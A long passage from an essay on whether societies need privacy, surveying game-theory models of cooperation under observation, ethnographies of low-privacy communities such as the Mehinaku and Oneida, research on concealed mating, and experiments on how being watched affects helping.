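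Anonymous totals also make it safer to start changing a bad norm. McAdams points out that anyone who criticises a norm invites the suspicion that they are secretly breaking it. A gay man who argued for repealing a law against homosexuality took that risk. A survey could show that many other men were gay without naming any of them. If violations had been completely hidden, each of these men would have thought he was nearly alone, and Popitz's mechanism would have protected a rule that should have collapsed.

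Rewriting a rule to allow common violations works less well when the rule improves behaviour without being fully obeyed. Suppose people who believe they should never lie tell two lies a day. If the rule allowed two, they might well tell three. Similarly, a rule that let everyone ride without paying would leave the trams without money. The hospital manager's case raises a different problem, because a rule could accurately list every excuse for turning a patient away, but managers who wanted to save money would soon learn to use the list.

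### What each side needs to be true

Popitz's argument works only for a rule that is worth keeping, that many ordinary people break, and that they mostly keep because they think others do. The group must also be unable to forgive violations openly or write a better rule. Small dishonesties, such as calling in sick to enjoy a sunny day, may meet these conditions. Serious abuse does not, because hiding it harms the victims to preserve everyone else's confidence in the norm.

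Exposing violations and rewriting the rules instead would work only if people judged well in the time they had, everyone trusted that harmless facts would have no consequences, and the new rules arrived before the old ones ruined too many people. A small workplace might manage this over a few months. A country that exposed everyone's lives at once would still have the same laws, prejudices and number of police officers the next day.

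Even if Popitz is right about many rules, it doesn't follow that no society could exist without privacy. Some norms would weaken, but people might adopt looser ones, add inspectors, or get used to not mentioning what they see. To support the stronger claim, Popitz's defenders would need a case in which exposure destroyed norms that people depended on and nothing adequate replaced them.

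## Formal models of cooperation and conformity under observation

Popitz feared that people would stop keeping rules if they could see how often others broke them. Game theorists more often start from the opposite idea, that people behave better when others will hear what they did. Their models show which assumptions make observation support cooperation and which make it harmful. They can't show how common either effect is, because they describe invented people with exact payoffs.

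### Helping people who have helped others

In the donation game, one player can pay a cost c to give another player a larger benefit b. Suppose c is $1 and b is $3. If two players help each other, each gains $2. But each would save $1 by refusing, whatever the other does, and if both refuse, neither gains anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which helping is cooperating and refusing is defecting.

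Neighbours who meet every week can return help and punish refusals themselves, but strangers who meet once have to rely on how other people will treat them later. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled this as indirect reciprocity, in which people help those they know to have helped others. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes their "image score", which rises by one when a player helps and falls by one when he refuses. Players help only those with a positive score.

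Nowak and Sigmund found that this requires q > c/b, where q is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation. The payoffs in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* show why. Suppose everyone helps unless they know that their partner is a defector. Two such players each earn b − c. A defector gets b from partners who don't know his reputation and nothing from the rest, so he earns (1 − q)b on average. He does worse than the others if

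(1 − q)b < b − c, which simplifies to q > c/b.

If helping a partner costs $1 and gives the partner $3, cooperation lasts only when people know their partner's reputation more than a third of the time. If they know it half the time, a defector earns $1.50 and a cooperator earns $2. If they know it a fifth of the time, a defector earns $2.40, more than the cooperator's $2, and cooperation breaks down.

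In this model, privacy hinders cooperation only beyond a certain level, and that level rises with the benefit of being helped. If the benefit were $20, q would need to exceed only one twentieth. Knowing reputations does not guarantee cooperation, because a population of people who never help can also last. A newcomer who helps strangers in such a population loses $1 each time and gets nothing back.

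Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, found that the threshold can disappear. They modelled a community that agrees on who has a good or bad reputation but sees only some of what people do. When nobody sees an act, the person who did it keeps his reputation. Cooperation then lasts under the same conditions as when everybody sees everything.

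If others see one act in ten, someone who refuses to help a person in good standing has a one in ten chance of getting a bad reputation. But a bad reputation lasts ten rounds on average, because others must see him act again before they revise it. He loses $3 of help in each round, or $30 in total. His expected loss is one tenth of $30, or $3, which is the same as if others saw every act and more than the $1 he saved by refusing. In general, if others see a fraction q of acts, the chance of a bad reputation is multiplied by q and its cost by 1/q, so the expected loss stays the same.

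Kim and Murase also modelled reputations that fade. In each meeting there is a chance of 1 − q that nobody knows the recipient's reputation, and people treat unknown recipients as good. A bad reputation then harms a person less on average, and it does not last longer to compensate. The payoffs again give the condition q > c/b. The two models give different results because people whom nobody has watched lately keep their old reputation in one and become strangers again in the other. A community can leave most acts unseen if it remembers the rest for a long time, or forget quickly if it sees a lot, but it may not be able to see little and also forget quickly.

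The cancellation also requires people to stay around. A seasonal worker who refuses to help in her last week can leave before anyone refuses to help her. Where reputations fade, punishment can make up for some of the missing information. If people also paid $1 to take $3 from a partner with a bad reputation, a bad reputation would cost $6 a round, and q would only have to exceed one sixth.

### What observers should know about a refusal

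According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once people make mistakes, such as failing to give help they meant to give. Refusing to help a defector lowers a person's score as much as refusing to help a generous neighbour, so people who punish defectors damage their own reputations. Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight norms that keep cooperation stable despite errors. Observers who follow these norms also need to know whom a person refused to help.

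Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, found that giving observers less information sometimes helps cooperation. In their model, strangers meet once, and each sees a few of the other's past actions, picked at random. A few people follow fixed habits whatever the payoffs, and including them is enough to undermine several earlier explanations of how strangers cooperate.

Whether cooperation lasts then depends on whether defecting gains more against a cooperator or against another defector. If it gains more against a cooperator, cooperation fails however many past actions people see. Someone with a record of defecting will probably defect again, so his partners gain less by defecting against him than against an honest person, and he gets more cooperation than honest people do. If defecting gains more against a defector, cooperation can last when people see at least two past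 actions. Everyone cooperates with a partner who has no observed defections, some people defect against a partner with one, and everyone defects against a partner with two or more.

In the donation game, refusing saves $1 whatever the partner does, so the game lies exactly on the border between these cases. Results from it may therefore not hold in games that differ only slightly.

Heller and Mohlin then varied what people see. Suppose two cooperators get $1 each, two defectors get nothing, and someone who defects against a cooperator gets $2 while the cooperator loses 50 cents. With these payoffs, cooperation fails if people see only what their partner did in the past, if they see what both sides did, or if they see only that a deal went wrong, as when a buyer and a seller blame each other online. But it can last if people see only how their partner treated cooperators, because they can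 then refuse to cooperate with defectors without spoiling their own records.

In this example, cooperation therefore requires some privacy, but only about how people treat cheats. Ohtsuki and Iwasa's norms deal with a similar problem by giving observers more information, so that they can recognise a justified refusal to help. That works only if the community agrees on who deserved help, whereas Heller and Mohlin's strangers see only one another's raw records.

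In *Social norms and cooperation in higher-order networks*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2024) simulated 300 players and also found that a moderate level of privacy helped cooperative norms survive. The players tended to copy the most successful neighbour they could see. A plausible explanation is that some privacy made them less likely to see a defector doing well.

### Players who can read each other's plans

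People can learn from a partner's reputation what he did before, but cooperation would be easier if they could see what he was about to do. Suppose two people each write a program to play the donation game for them once, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) credits McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) with showing that such programs can cooperate. A simple one cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

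If both people submit this program, each earns $2. If one submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the person who switched earns nothing at best. Neither gains by switching, so the pair of programs is what Moshe Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. If the programs couldn't read each other's code, each person would do better to submit one that defects.

Cooperation that depends on programs being identical is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that such programs would defect if someone added a harmless comment to one of them. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses mathematical logic to build programs that can cooperate without being identical, and that never cooperate with a defector.

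*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

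The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system can prove that a statement's provability would make it true, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then guarantees that such a proof exists.

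Duclaux and colleagues also tested programs that get only partial information about each other. More transparency made more cooperation possible, and it led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population. But even with full transparency, two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

A program equilibrium works because neither player can rewrite the code after the other's program has read it. People are harder to read than programs, and they can change their minds. Published bylaws and constitutions come closer to meeting this condition than a friend's good intentions do. Cooperation between two players can also harm everyone else. The two roofing firms that rigged a school's contract would trust each other more if each could check the other's bid, and a voter who can prove how he voted can sell his vote more easily.

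### Doubt about a partner when the end is known

Suppose Rosa and Colin will play a prisoner's dilemma 1,000 times, and both know which round is last. In round 1,000 they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. That leaves them nothing to protect in round 999, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. They never cooperate if it is common knowledge that both are rational and self-interested, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

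Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a little doubt about the other player can lead self-interested players to cooperate. Suppose Colin thinks there is a small chance, δ, that Rosa can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying his previous move. In fact, she is as self-interested as he is. If she ever defects when a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated, he will know she isn't one, and both will defect for the rest of the game. So she plays tit-for-tat while enough rounds remain to make his doubt worth preserving, and he has good reason to cooperate with her.

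Suppose each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Let T be what a player gets for defecting against a cooperator, and S, a negative number, what the cooperator gets. Rosa is certain to play tit-for-tat while more than

(2T − 4S + 2δ)/δ

rounds remain. If T is 1.5, S is −1 and δ is 10 percent, that comes to 72 rounds. She therefore plays tit-for-tat for at least the first 928 of the 1,000 rounds, and in a game of 10,000 rounds her behaviour would still be uncertain only in the last 72. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last longer than this.

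Cooperation here requires some privacy about motives. If Colin could read Rosa's mind and both of them knew it, they would defect from the start. But very little privacy is enough. Even if Colin knows that Rosa is self-interested, she keeps playing tit-for-tat as long as she isn't sure that he knows, and he goes along because he benefits. They resemble Nagel's two writers, who get along by not mentioning the hostile review.

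Andreoni and Miller tested the model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it appeared to predict behaviour well. But the model needs a last round that everyone knows about. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small doubt about the number of rounds can also make cooperation possible. If the game never ends, players can sustain cooperation without any such doubt. Most friendships and businesses have no fixed final day, so they don't depend on this sort of privacy, although people on fixed-term contracts might.

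### News that destroys insurance

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that information can prevent people from insuring each other if it arrives too early. Suppose two households have $100,000 each. They know that a flood will do $64,000 of damage to one of them, with equal odds for each. If they agree beforehand to share the loss, both will have $68,000. But if someone announces which house will flood before they agree, the safe household has no reason to share the loss. It keeps its $100,000, and the other household is left with $36,000.

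The average is still $68,000, but most people dislike such a gamble. Economists often model this by valuing wealth at its square root, so an extra dollar matters less to someone who is rich. With wealth in thousands of dollars, the gamble is worth (√100 + √36)/2 = 8 to each household, the same as having $64,000 for certain. Before the announcement, each household would therefore pay up to $4,000 to prevent it.

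The announcement is harmful because nobody can do anything about the flood. If the warning let the unlucky household rescue a little over $6,000 of its property, both households would rather have the warning than the insurance. If they signed the insurance agreement before the announcement, the announcement would do no harm.

Hirshleifer's argument is about facts that neither side knows, so it supports shared ignorance more than secrecy. A household that secretly knew it was safe would still refuse to share the loss. The argument therefore supports a ban on insurers requiring genetic tests more than it supports a customer's right to hide a result she already has.

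### Degrees, blogs and hats

The economist Michael Spence showed in the 1970s how people can waste money proving their worth. Suppose half of all workers produce $60,000 a year and half produce $40,000. Employers can't tell them apart, so everyone earns $50,000. Employers then start asking for a degree that teaches nothing useful. Earning it costs the more productive workers the equivalent of $15,000 a year and the others, who find it harder, $25,000. Employers pay $60,000 to people with the degree and $40,000 to people without it.

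Productive workers get the degree because it leaves them with $45,000 ($60,000 minus $15,000), which is more than the $40,000 they would earn without it. The others don't, because it would leave them with only $35,000 ($60,000 minus $25,000). Both groups are worse off than before. If employers could not see who had the degree, nobody would pay for it. Participants in the blackmail debate cited losses of this kind in defence of privacy.

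However, this result depends on the numbers. If only one worker in ten were productive, everyone would earn $42,000 without degrees, and the productive workers would gain by standing out. Employers might also use the information to give people more suitable jobs. More openness, like more privacy, could end the waste. With a free and accurate test of ability, productive workers would earn $60,000 and the others $40,000, and nobody would need the degree, though the less productive workers would still prefer privacy.

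What people read can also reveal something about them. *Perception Games and Privacy* (Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2014) gives the example of Alice, who is either left-wing or right-wing and can follow one of two political blogs. Following the one that fits her views increases her utility by 1, and having her views fully exposed reduces it by 1. If nobody is watching, she follows the blog she likes and gets a utility of 1.

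If someone may be watching, three outcomes are stable. In the first, Alice follows the blog she likes and loses as much from exposure as she gains from reading. In the other two, she follows the same blog whatever her views, either the left-wing one or the right-wing one. Her choice then reveals nothing about her views, but she may have to read a blog she doesn't want.

If people read what they really want to while being observed, the observer can't conclude that they don't mind exposure. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky show that when most people don't mind being exposed, the minority who do may end up revealing everything too. This is another possible explanation of the privacy paradox. But they also found an example in which two people who care about privacy are both better off with less secrecy.

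A numerical example also helps explain how Hanson's imaginary society gets stuck wearing hats. Suppose it has 100 members, and people want to avoid ten of them, who never wear hats. For each of the other 90, wearing a hat is a nuisance that costs $1 a day, but being taken for one of the ten would cost $5. If only one of the 90 goes bareheaded, strangers who see him will think there is a 10 in 11 chance that he is someone to avoid. That costs him about $4.55 on average, so he wears the hat. If everyone went bareheaded, the chance would be one in ten and the average cost 50 cents, so nobody would wear a hat.

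Both outcomes are stable, and the society would switch to bare heads once more than 40 of the 90 sensible people stopped wearing hats. Hanson suggests that better methods of identifying the people others want to avoid would be another way out. People would then learn nothing from a bare head, and the 90 could dress as they liked, though the ten would lose whatever protection they had.

### Experts who choose what looks clever

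*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) gives a model in which a fair judge discourages good work, as the editor who could read every draft might. The model can be illustrated with a fund manager who must decide whether to sell before a possible crash. A crash and a calm market are equally likely, and half of all managers are good. Good managers always foresee a crash, but if the market will stay calm, they can only guess. Bad managers always guess. Managers don't know which kind they are.

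If managers act on their own judgement, they are right in three quarters of crashes and half of calm markets, or five eighths of the time overall. When investors see only the results, a success raises their belief that a manager is good from one half to three fifths, and a failure lowers it to one third. A manager who wants to impress them therefore tries to be right.

Now suppose investors can see his trades too. Good managers never hold shares before a crash, so anyone who does must be bad. Managers who sell before a crash have a two-thirds chance of being good. If the market stays calm, investors learn nothing from either choice. Selling never looks worse than holding and sometimes looks better, so even a manager who expects calm sells. Once all managers sell, they are right only half the time, and investors learn nothing about which ones are good.

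Seeing trades can still help investors. If good managers were also right at least three quarters of the time in calm markets, the risk of being wrong would keep managers honest, and seeing their trades would help investors choose between them. Seeing trades causes problems when one choice is a much better sign of ability than the other. Seeing results helps in either case, since conformists have to worry about failing. Prat thinks this supports keeping decisions confidential until people can see their consequences, and cites Sweden, which releases working papers only after officials have carried out a decision.

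Investors also have to commit in advance not to look at a manager's trades. Once he has traded, they always gain by looking, so a casual promise not to is hard to believe. Prat mentions, as possible evidence, a 1992 study in which American pension funds, whose professional investors discuss strategy with managers, did worse than mutual funds. This fits the model, but the two kinds of fund could differ in many other ways.

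Committees can have a similar problem. In the model of *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, members who meet in secret pool what they know and vote accordingly. When outsiders can see both the discussion and the vote, each member votes for his original opinion, and less able members do so even when they now think it is wrong. Presumably they fear that changing sides would reveal how little they knew.

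### Good deeds as evidence of what people value

Ali and Bénabou (2020), in *Image versus Information*, model how much publicity a well-meaning government should give to people's conduct. In the model, people contribute to a public good, such as a park, because they like contributing, think the park is valuable, and want to look generous. Publicity strengthens the last motive, which raises contributions and costs the government almost nothing. This is useful because people would otherwise leave too much to others.

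But the government also looks at total contributions to judge how valuable the park is and decide how much public money to spend on it. In a simplified version, the average contribution equals the park's value plus people's concern for their image multiplied by the amount of publicity. Suppose the park's value is either $8 or $12 a person and the concern for image is either 2 or 4, and the government doesn't know which. Without publicity, people contribute an average of $8 or $12, so the government can infer the park's value. With publicity at 2, the average is between $12 and $20. An average of $16 could then mean a valuable park and a weak concern for image, or a less valuable park and a strong concern.

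Publicity also makes contributions vary with how much people care about their image, which is unrelated to the park's value. If the standard deviation of that concern is half its average, this variation alone lowers the best level of publicity to 80 percent of what it would be if the concern were fixed. The risk of misjudging the park's value lowers it further. Ali and Bénabou assume that the government is benevolent, that publicity is free and that nobody misuses the information, so their case for privacy doesn't depend on fears of a malicious state.

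Ali and Bénabou apply the same reasoning to social norms and predict that norms and institutions will be slow to adapt in small villages and other close-knit groups. If people obey a norm because they fear stigma, their behaviour is a poor guide to what they think of it, and the law may not catch up when opinions change.

An anonymous survey would undermine the norms Popitz wanted to protect, but it would help the government in Ali and Bénabou's model, which needs to see the total but should partly hide what each person did. If the survey were perfect, the government would no longer need to learn from contributions, which would remove much of the case against making them public. Ali and Bénabou reply that polls are expensive and that people may answer falsely, either to influence policy or to avoid admitting unpopular views.

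### When cooperation depends on privacy

Cooperation requires privacy in Kreps and colleagues' model and in some of Heller and Mohlin's games, but only in special circumstances. Rosa and Colin could cooperate without hiding anything if their game had no fixed end. Heller and Mohlin's strangers might not need to hide how they treat cheats if their community could agree on which refusals were justified. The flood insurance requires shared ignorance only if the households haven't signed before the news arrives.

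In the models of degrees, hats, experts and public goods, privacy is useful but not necessary. People still work, deal with one another and contribute when others can see them, but they waste money or make worse decisions. Models of indirect reciprocity and program equilibrium support the opposite conclusion, that cooperation among strangers can fail if they know too little about one another.

As with the editor and her reporters, whether information can be safely revealed depends a lot on whether people can commit themselves in advance. Households can safely hear the forecast if they have already signed, and investors could safely see a manager's trades if they could convincingly promise to ignore them.

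The effects of observation also depend on whether observers see the fact they care about or only a sign of it. Employers care about ability but see a degree, and Hanson's strangers want to know whom to avoid but see a bare head. In both cases, people spend resources to control the sign. Either hiding the sign or revealing the fact would stop this, so the harm done by partial openness is not in itself an argument for privacy.

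## Ethnography and history of societies with little privacy

If any society has lasted without privacy, then privacy isn't strictly necessary. Finding out whether one has requires evidence from real societies rather than game theory models. Anthropologists have lived in villages where people see and hear nearly everything their neighbours do. One of the best known of these villages is in central Brazil.

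### The Mehinaku village

The anthropologist Thomas Gregor began living with the Mehinaku (also spelled Mehinacu) in 1967. Their houses stand in a circle around an open space that everyone can watch. According to Intercontinental Cry, each house holds a family of ten or twelve and has no inner walls, and villagers know one another's footprints well enough to draw them from memory. A man who secretly goes to meet a lover leaves footprints that his wife's brother can recognize. People usually learn from gossip what they don't see for themselves.

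The villagers had ways of regaining some privacy. Gregor found hidden paths and clearings in the forest where couples could meet. People avoided asking awkward questions, and lied readily when asked one. *Exposure and seclusion* (Gregor, 1970) also describes long periods of formal isolation. Adolescents spent months or years behind a partition inside the house, and new parents and the recently widowed withdrew in a similar way.

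In *Mehinaku*, Gregor compares village life to theatre, because people advertise their good conduct and skilfully cover up thefts and affairs. One chapter is titled "Theft and How to Get Away with It". Gregor later counted 88 ongoing affairs among the village's 37 adults, and he thought they strengthened the village by creating lasting ties between its families. Since an outsider could count the affairs, the villagers must often have known about them and chosen to say nothing.

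The Mehinaku show that a community can last without private bedrooms or unobserved journeys. They still have some privacy and take trouble to get it, but it is less certain whether they need it. They believe that seclusion helps boys grow strong, and the idea that it makes up for exposure is an anthropologist's interpretation. A boy secluded behind a partition is also still within earshot of everyone else in the house.

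Third Bit claims more broadly that all societies that organised the passage to adulthood gave young people some time or place outside normal scrutiny, such as initiation rites out of the community's view or houses that elders could not enter. The Mehinaku fit this pattern, but a few examples can't establish it for all societies.

### The Tuareg veil

Tuareg men in the Sahara veil their faces, though women don't have to. Robert Murphy's 1964 essay *Social distance and the veil* explains the men's veil as a way to stay reserved in company. Neighbours still recognise a veiled man, but they can't see his mouth, so they find it harder to tell whether he is amused or offended. He raises the veil higher in front of his superiors and his wife's parents. Murphy thought Tuareg men had a particular need for reserve because they often marry relatives. A man's uncle may also be his father-in-law, and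 the two relationships call for different manners.

In *Why do the Tuaregs veil their faces?*, Casajus (1985) objected that Murphy's idea of social distance is too broad to explain the veil. Women also have to keep their distance from some people, yet they leave their faces bare. Tuareg men call themselves "those who wear the veil", so the veil may have more to do with identity than with concealment. Murphy could answer that women keep their distance by other means, but then the need for distance doesn't explain why men use a veil.

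The veil hides a man's expression from relatives who already know a great deal about him. This example is far too narrow to support Murphy's conclusion that society could not last if people knew too much of one another.

### Privacy by walls and privacy by manners

The psychologist Irwin Altman reviewed ethnographies in 1977, concentrating on societies that seemed to have the most or least privacy. He also looked at family relationships, such as those between spouses and between in-laws. He concluded that people in all cultures regulate privacy, but by different means.

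The anthropologist Clifford Geertz contrasted home life on two Indonesian islands, Java and Bali. The Javanese houses he knew had thin, loosely woven walls and often no doors, and outsiders wandered in for much of the day. People protected themselves by speaking softly and hiding their feelings, even from their own families. Balinese families lived behind high walls and were much more open with one another inside them.

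Manners also protected privacy in a Kekchi Maya village in Belize, according to *What's private depends on who you are and where you live*, an anthropologist's article in The Conversation (republished by Brewminate). In 1979 and 1980, large families there dressed and had sex in a single shared room, and kept their modesty "because nobody looked". Anyone could have peered through the gaps in the house walls, but a polite visitor stood about 20 feet from the door. This privacy was real, but it depended on the neighbours continuing to respect it.

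Altman's conclusion is hard to disprove because he counted so many things as ways of regulating privacy. If a lowered voice or a blank expression counts, only a society without manners could be an exception. He also chose many of his cases for their contrast, so they are not a representative sample. His review is good evidence that people can replace one form of privacy with another, but weaker evidence that a society would fail without any.

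Some societies have protected the privacy of groups more than that of their members. According to Third Bit, Ottoman law barred the state and the community from entering a household without cause, but the protection applied to the household as a unit. Japanese tradition similarly kept outsiders from looking into the home, while family members expected less privacy from one another.

Villagers who can hide little from one another may still need to hide things from outsiders, such as their harvest from a tax collector. In *Inside the Fence*, a study of a Maya village in Mexico, Haviland and Haviland (1982) note that colonial officials, revolutionaries and development workers have all tried to overcome the guarded privacy of peasants.

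### Why couples hide sex that everyone accepts

The biologist Yitzchak Ben Mocha has proposed that hiding sex evolved because it preserves cooperation. For *Why do human and non-human species conceal mating?* (2020), he analysed more than 4,572 ethnographies of 249 cultures and found that a preference for hiding sex was widespread. According to Newsweek's *We may have evolved to have sex in private to stop others*, people in "virtually all" of these cultures tried to hide it, although their living conditions sometimes prevented it.

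Ben Mocha considered only socially accepted sex, such as sex between spouses, because people who commit adultery or incest have an obvious reason to hide it. He also excluded public sex at festivals, so his finding doesn't rule out that some of the same societies allow it on special occasions. In earlier work, he and two colleagues suggested the Canela of Brazil and the Huaorani of Ecuador as possible examples of milder sexual privacy.

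The evidence is also thin for such a large sample. Hewlett (2010) points out that anthropologists rarely discuss sex in their ethnographies. Ben Mocha himself told Newsweek that people may avoid having sex in front of an anthropologist whose culture disapproves of it. That would make hiding seem more common than it is.

His explanation came from the Arabian babbler, a bird that lives in groups in which one dominant pair produces about 95 percent of the young and other adults help to feed them. Ben Mocha, Mundry and Pika (2018), in *Why hide?*, recorded 56 mating attempts in an Israeli nature reserve, and the birds hid every one from the rest of their group. In 73 percent of the attempts for which the researchers knew the distance, the pair was more than 100 metres from the group. In four groups that the researchers monitored, any member was that far away only 11 percent of the time.

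Ben Mocha and colleagues used these observations to test three explanations:

- If the birds were hiding from predators, they should have preferred to mate under cover. Cover was always within ten metres, but they used it in only 29 of the 56 attempts.
- If dominant males were showing off their power to mate undisturbed, they should have courted females in front of subordinates. They hid their courtship from every other adult.
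- If dominant birds feared interference, subordinates should sometimes have attacked them. None did, but the dominant pair still stopped whenever they noticed one watching.

The researchers then proposed a fourth explanation, that mating out of sight lets the dominant pair keep both its monopoly on breeding and its helpers. Helpers who watch the pair mate might become aroused, and then fight for a chance to breed or leave the group. Human couples face a similar problem, because most societies restrict who may have sex with whom, while parents depend on other adults to help raise their children.

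On this account, couples mainly need to keep others from seeing them have sex, so darkness or a curtain would be enough, even if the neighbours know what they are doing. Ben Mocha told National Geographic that hiding sex is mostly about "concealing the stimulus, and not the fact that it happens".

Research on other animals suggests different reasons for hiding sex. *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour*, a study of captive macaques, found that females and lower-ranking males moved away from the top-ranking male before mating. This avoids a competitor, but Ben Mocha and colleagues reply that avoiding competitors can't explain why dominant babblers or married people hide, since nobody is expected to interrupt them. Their reply is more convincing for babblers than for people, because a husband may have the village's approval and still have a stronger rival. People could therefore have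 started hiding sex to avoid fights, whether or not they needed anyone's help with the children.

Skepchick's *Why do humans have sex in private* (2020) mentions another possibility, that females hide mating to conceal who the father is. A bird researcher proposed this for acorn woodpeckers. It fits affairs better than marriages, since people will assume a husband is the father even if he and his wife have sex in private. But if all couples hide, a woman who is out of sight with someone else attracts less suspicion.

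Skepchick also objects that birds and humans may hide sex for unrelated reasons. Ben Mocha and colleagues accept that the behaviour evolved separately in the two species, but argue that similar pressures produced it in both. Biologists often reason this way, but with only two species it is easy to find some pressure that both share. The researchers also thought of their explanation after seeing the results, as they acknowledge, so it needs testing on new cases.

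They predicted that people would hide sex less in societies with more sexual freedom or less need for cooperation. In his doctoral thesis, *Social cognition and social behaviour in cooperatively breeding Arabian babblers* (2020), Ben Mocha reports a preliminary comparison in which people hid sex more in cultures with more exclusive couples. That supports the prediction about sexual freedom, but a strict religion could produce both exclusivity and modesty. Couples hiding sex from rivals would also produce the same pattern.

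None of these studies measured whether people cooperate less after seeing others have sex. Researchers could test this by comparing quarrels and shared childcare in a village before and after families built inner walls. For now, the hypothesis is a plausible account of how this preference began. Even if it is correct, it applies only to groups that combine restricted mating with heavy dependence on one another. The other great apes do not regularly hide mating in this way, though many live in lasting groups.

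### Posner on order and invention

Posner took a more balanced view of privacy when he wrote about small-scale societies in 1980. People without police or written records can rely on watchful neighbours to detect wrongdoing. Neighbours who can see one another's supplies can also insure one another. For example, an agreement that successful hunters will share with the rest works only if they can't hide their meat.

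Posner argued that having little privacy slows innovation, and he defended trade secrets for the same reason. Where there are no patents, a woman who invents a better fish trap can profit from it only until her neighbours see and copy it.

The Mehinaku case only partly supports Posner's claim about order. Villagers see much of what their neighbours do, yet theft and affairs are common. Observation makes punishment possible, but someone who recognises a thief's footprints still has to decide whether to accuse a person he will live beside for the rest of his life.

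The claim about innovation is harder to test, because small societies without writing also have fewer inventors, fewer trading partners and less spare food to live on while experimenting. Any of these could slow invention even if people had more privacy. Copying also benefits the whole village, which gets a better trap at once. And a society can reward inventors with patents or prizes instead of secrecy. Posner's argument therefore gives privacy a role that law can later take over, unlike Reiman's argument that people need privacy to think for themselves.

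### Mutual criticism at Oneida

The Oneida Community in New York State gave its members little privacy, as a matter of principle. John Humphrey Noyes, a Protestant preacher, founded it in 1848, and it grew to about 300 people who owned their property in common. In a practice they called mutual criticism, a member listened while a committee or the whole community listed his faults. Members also practised "complex marriage", in which every man was considered married to every woman. They arranged sexual meetings through a third person, and the community treated exclusive love as selfish.

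The journalist Charles Nordhoff watched a criticism session in the 1870s. As members called a young man named Charles haughty and found other faults in him, he turned pale and began to sweat. Noyes then told the meeting that Charles had fallen in love with a woman who was expecting his child, and that he had agreed to separate from her and let another man take his place.

This way of life lasted for about thirty years. The community lost money at first, but it prospered once its steel-trap business grew in the later 1850s. So people can cooperate closely even with little privacy. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared nine long-lived American communes of the period with 21 that failed sooner, and found that confession and mutual criticism were more common in those that lasted. But devout communities may have been more likely both to adopt these practices and to stay together, so the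 practices may not be why they lasted.

Oneida's communal life ended because clergymen campaigned against its sexual practices, members disagreed about who should succeed Noyes, and many of the younger ones wanted ordinary marriages. Noyes fled to Canada in 1879 because he feared arrest. The community gave up complex marriage that summer and became a company in 1881. The members who wanted to marry did want a relationship that the community would not supervise, but lack of privacy was not the only reason the community broke up.

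Oneida also kept more privacy than its principles suggest. Noyes seldom faced criticism from other members, so observation was not fully mutual. Members had bedrooms and had sex in private, even though they rejected exclusive couples. This fits poorly with Ben Mocha's prediction, but most of the founders had grown up in ordinary American families and may have kept the habit.

### From villages to societies of strangers

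People in these communities did without separate rooms, unnoticed journeys and, at Oneida, control over who discussed their faults, so a small group can cooperate without those forms of privacy. A city may still need them. A Mehinaku who learns that a neighbour stole some fish has known him for decades and can weigh the theft against everything else he has done, whereas an employer who finds an old theft in an applicant's record may know nothing else about her and has other applicants to choose from.

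Villagers can also watch the people who watch them. If a man spreads stories about his neighbour's affair, the neighbour probably knows something about him that he could repeat in return. A city resident has no such leverage over a company or a police force that keeps records on her. But strangers care less about one another's lives, and someone with a bad reputation can move to another district. So people in a city might find the same exposure harder or easier to live with than villagers do.

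Ethnographers mostly describe communities that survived long enough for someone to visit them. If others broke up because their members couldn't get away from one another, the survivors would make life without privacy look easier than it is. Small groups can also split after a quarrel, with one family building its house somewhere else, whereas citizens of a large state usually can't escape its officials by moving.

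## Experiments on how people act when watched

Experimenters can choose at random whom to watch, and compare those people with others they leave alone. This helps them separate the effects of exposure from other influences, which ethnographers struggle to do because they can't decide which villages have thin walls. Most of the experiments test whether people give, vote or save energy more readily when others will find out, and a few test what people do worse when watched.

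### How much observation adds to helping

*Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 results from 117 papers, covering 788,164 people. Each study compared people whose conduct was more visible with a control group, looking at whether they gave money, donated blood, volunteered, voted or helped in other ways. The average correlation between visibility and helping was 0.141 (95 percent confidence interval 0.106 to 0.175). If half the people in a group were watched and half of the whole group helped, a correlation of 0.141 would mean that about 57 percent of the watched people helped, compared with 43 percent of the others.

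Bradley and colleagues estimate that the true effect of being watched varies widely between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.179, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, being watched would make people less helpful in roughly one setting in five. They cite field experiments in Morocco in which people gave less to charity when others could see, perhaps because Islamic teaching praises charity given in secret.

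Some of the variation fits the models of indirect reciprocity. The correlation was 0.248 when a choice could affect how others later treated the person who made it, and 0.119 when it could not. It was 0.269 in studies with repeated decisions and 0.106 in studies with only one. But onlookers who took no part had a larger effect than fellow players (0.352 versus 0.154), even though fellow players can more easily reward or punish. In one study the onlookers stood directly behind the players, so discomfort may explain part of this difference. When Bradley and colleagues tested all the important factors together, only repetition still predicted a larger effect.

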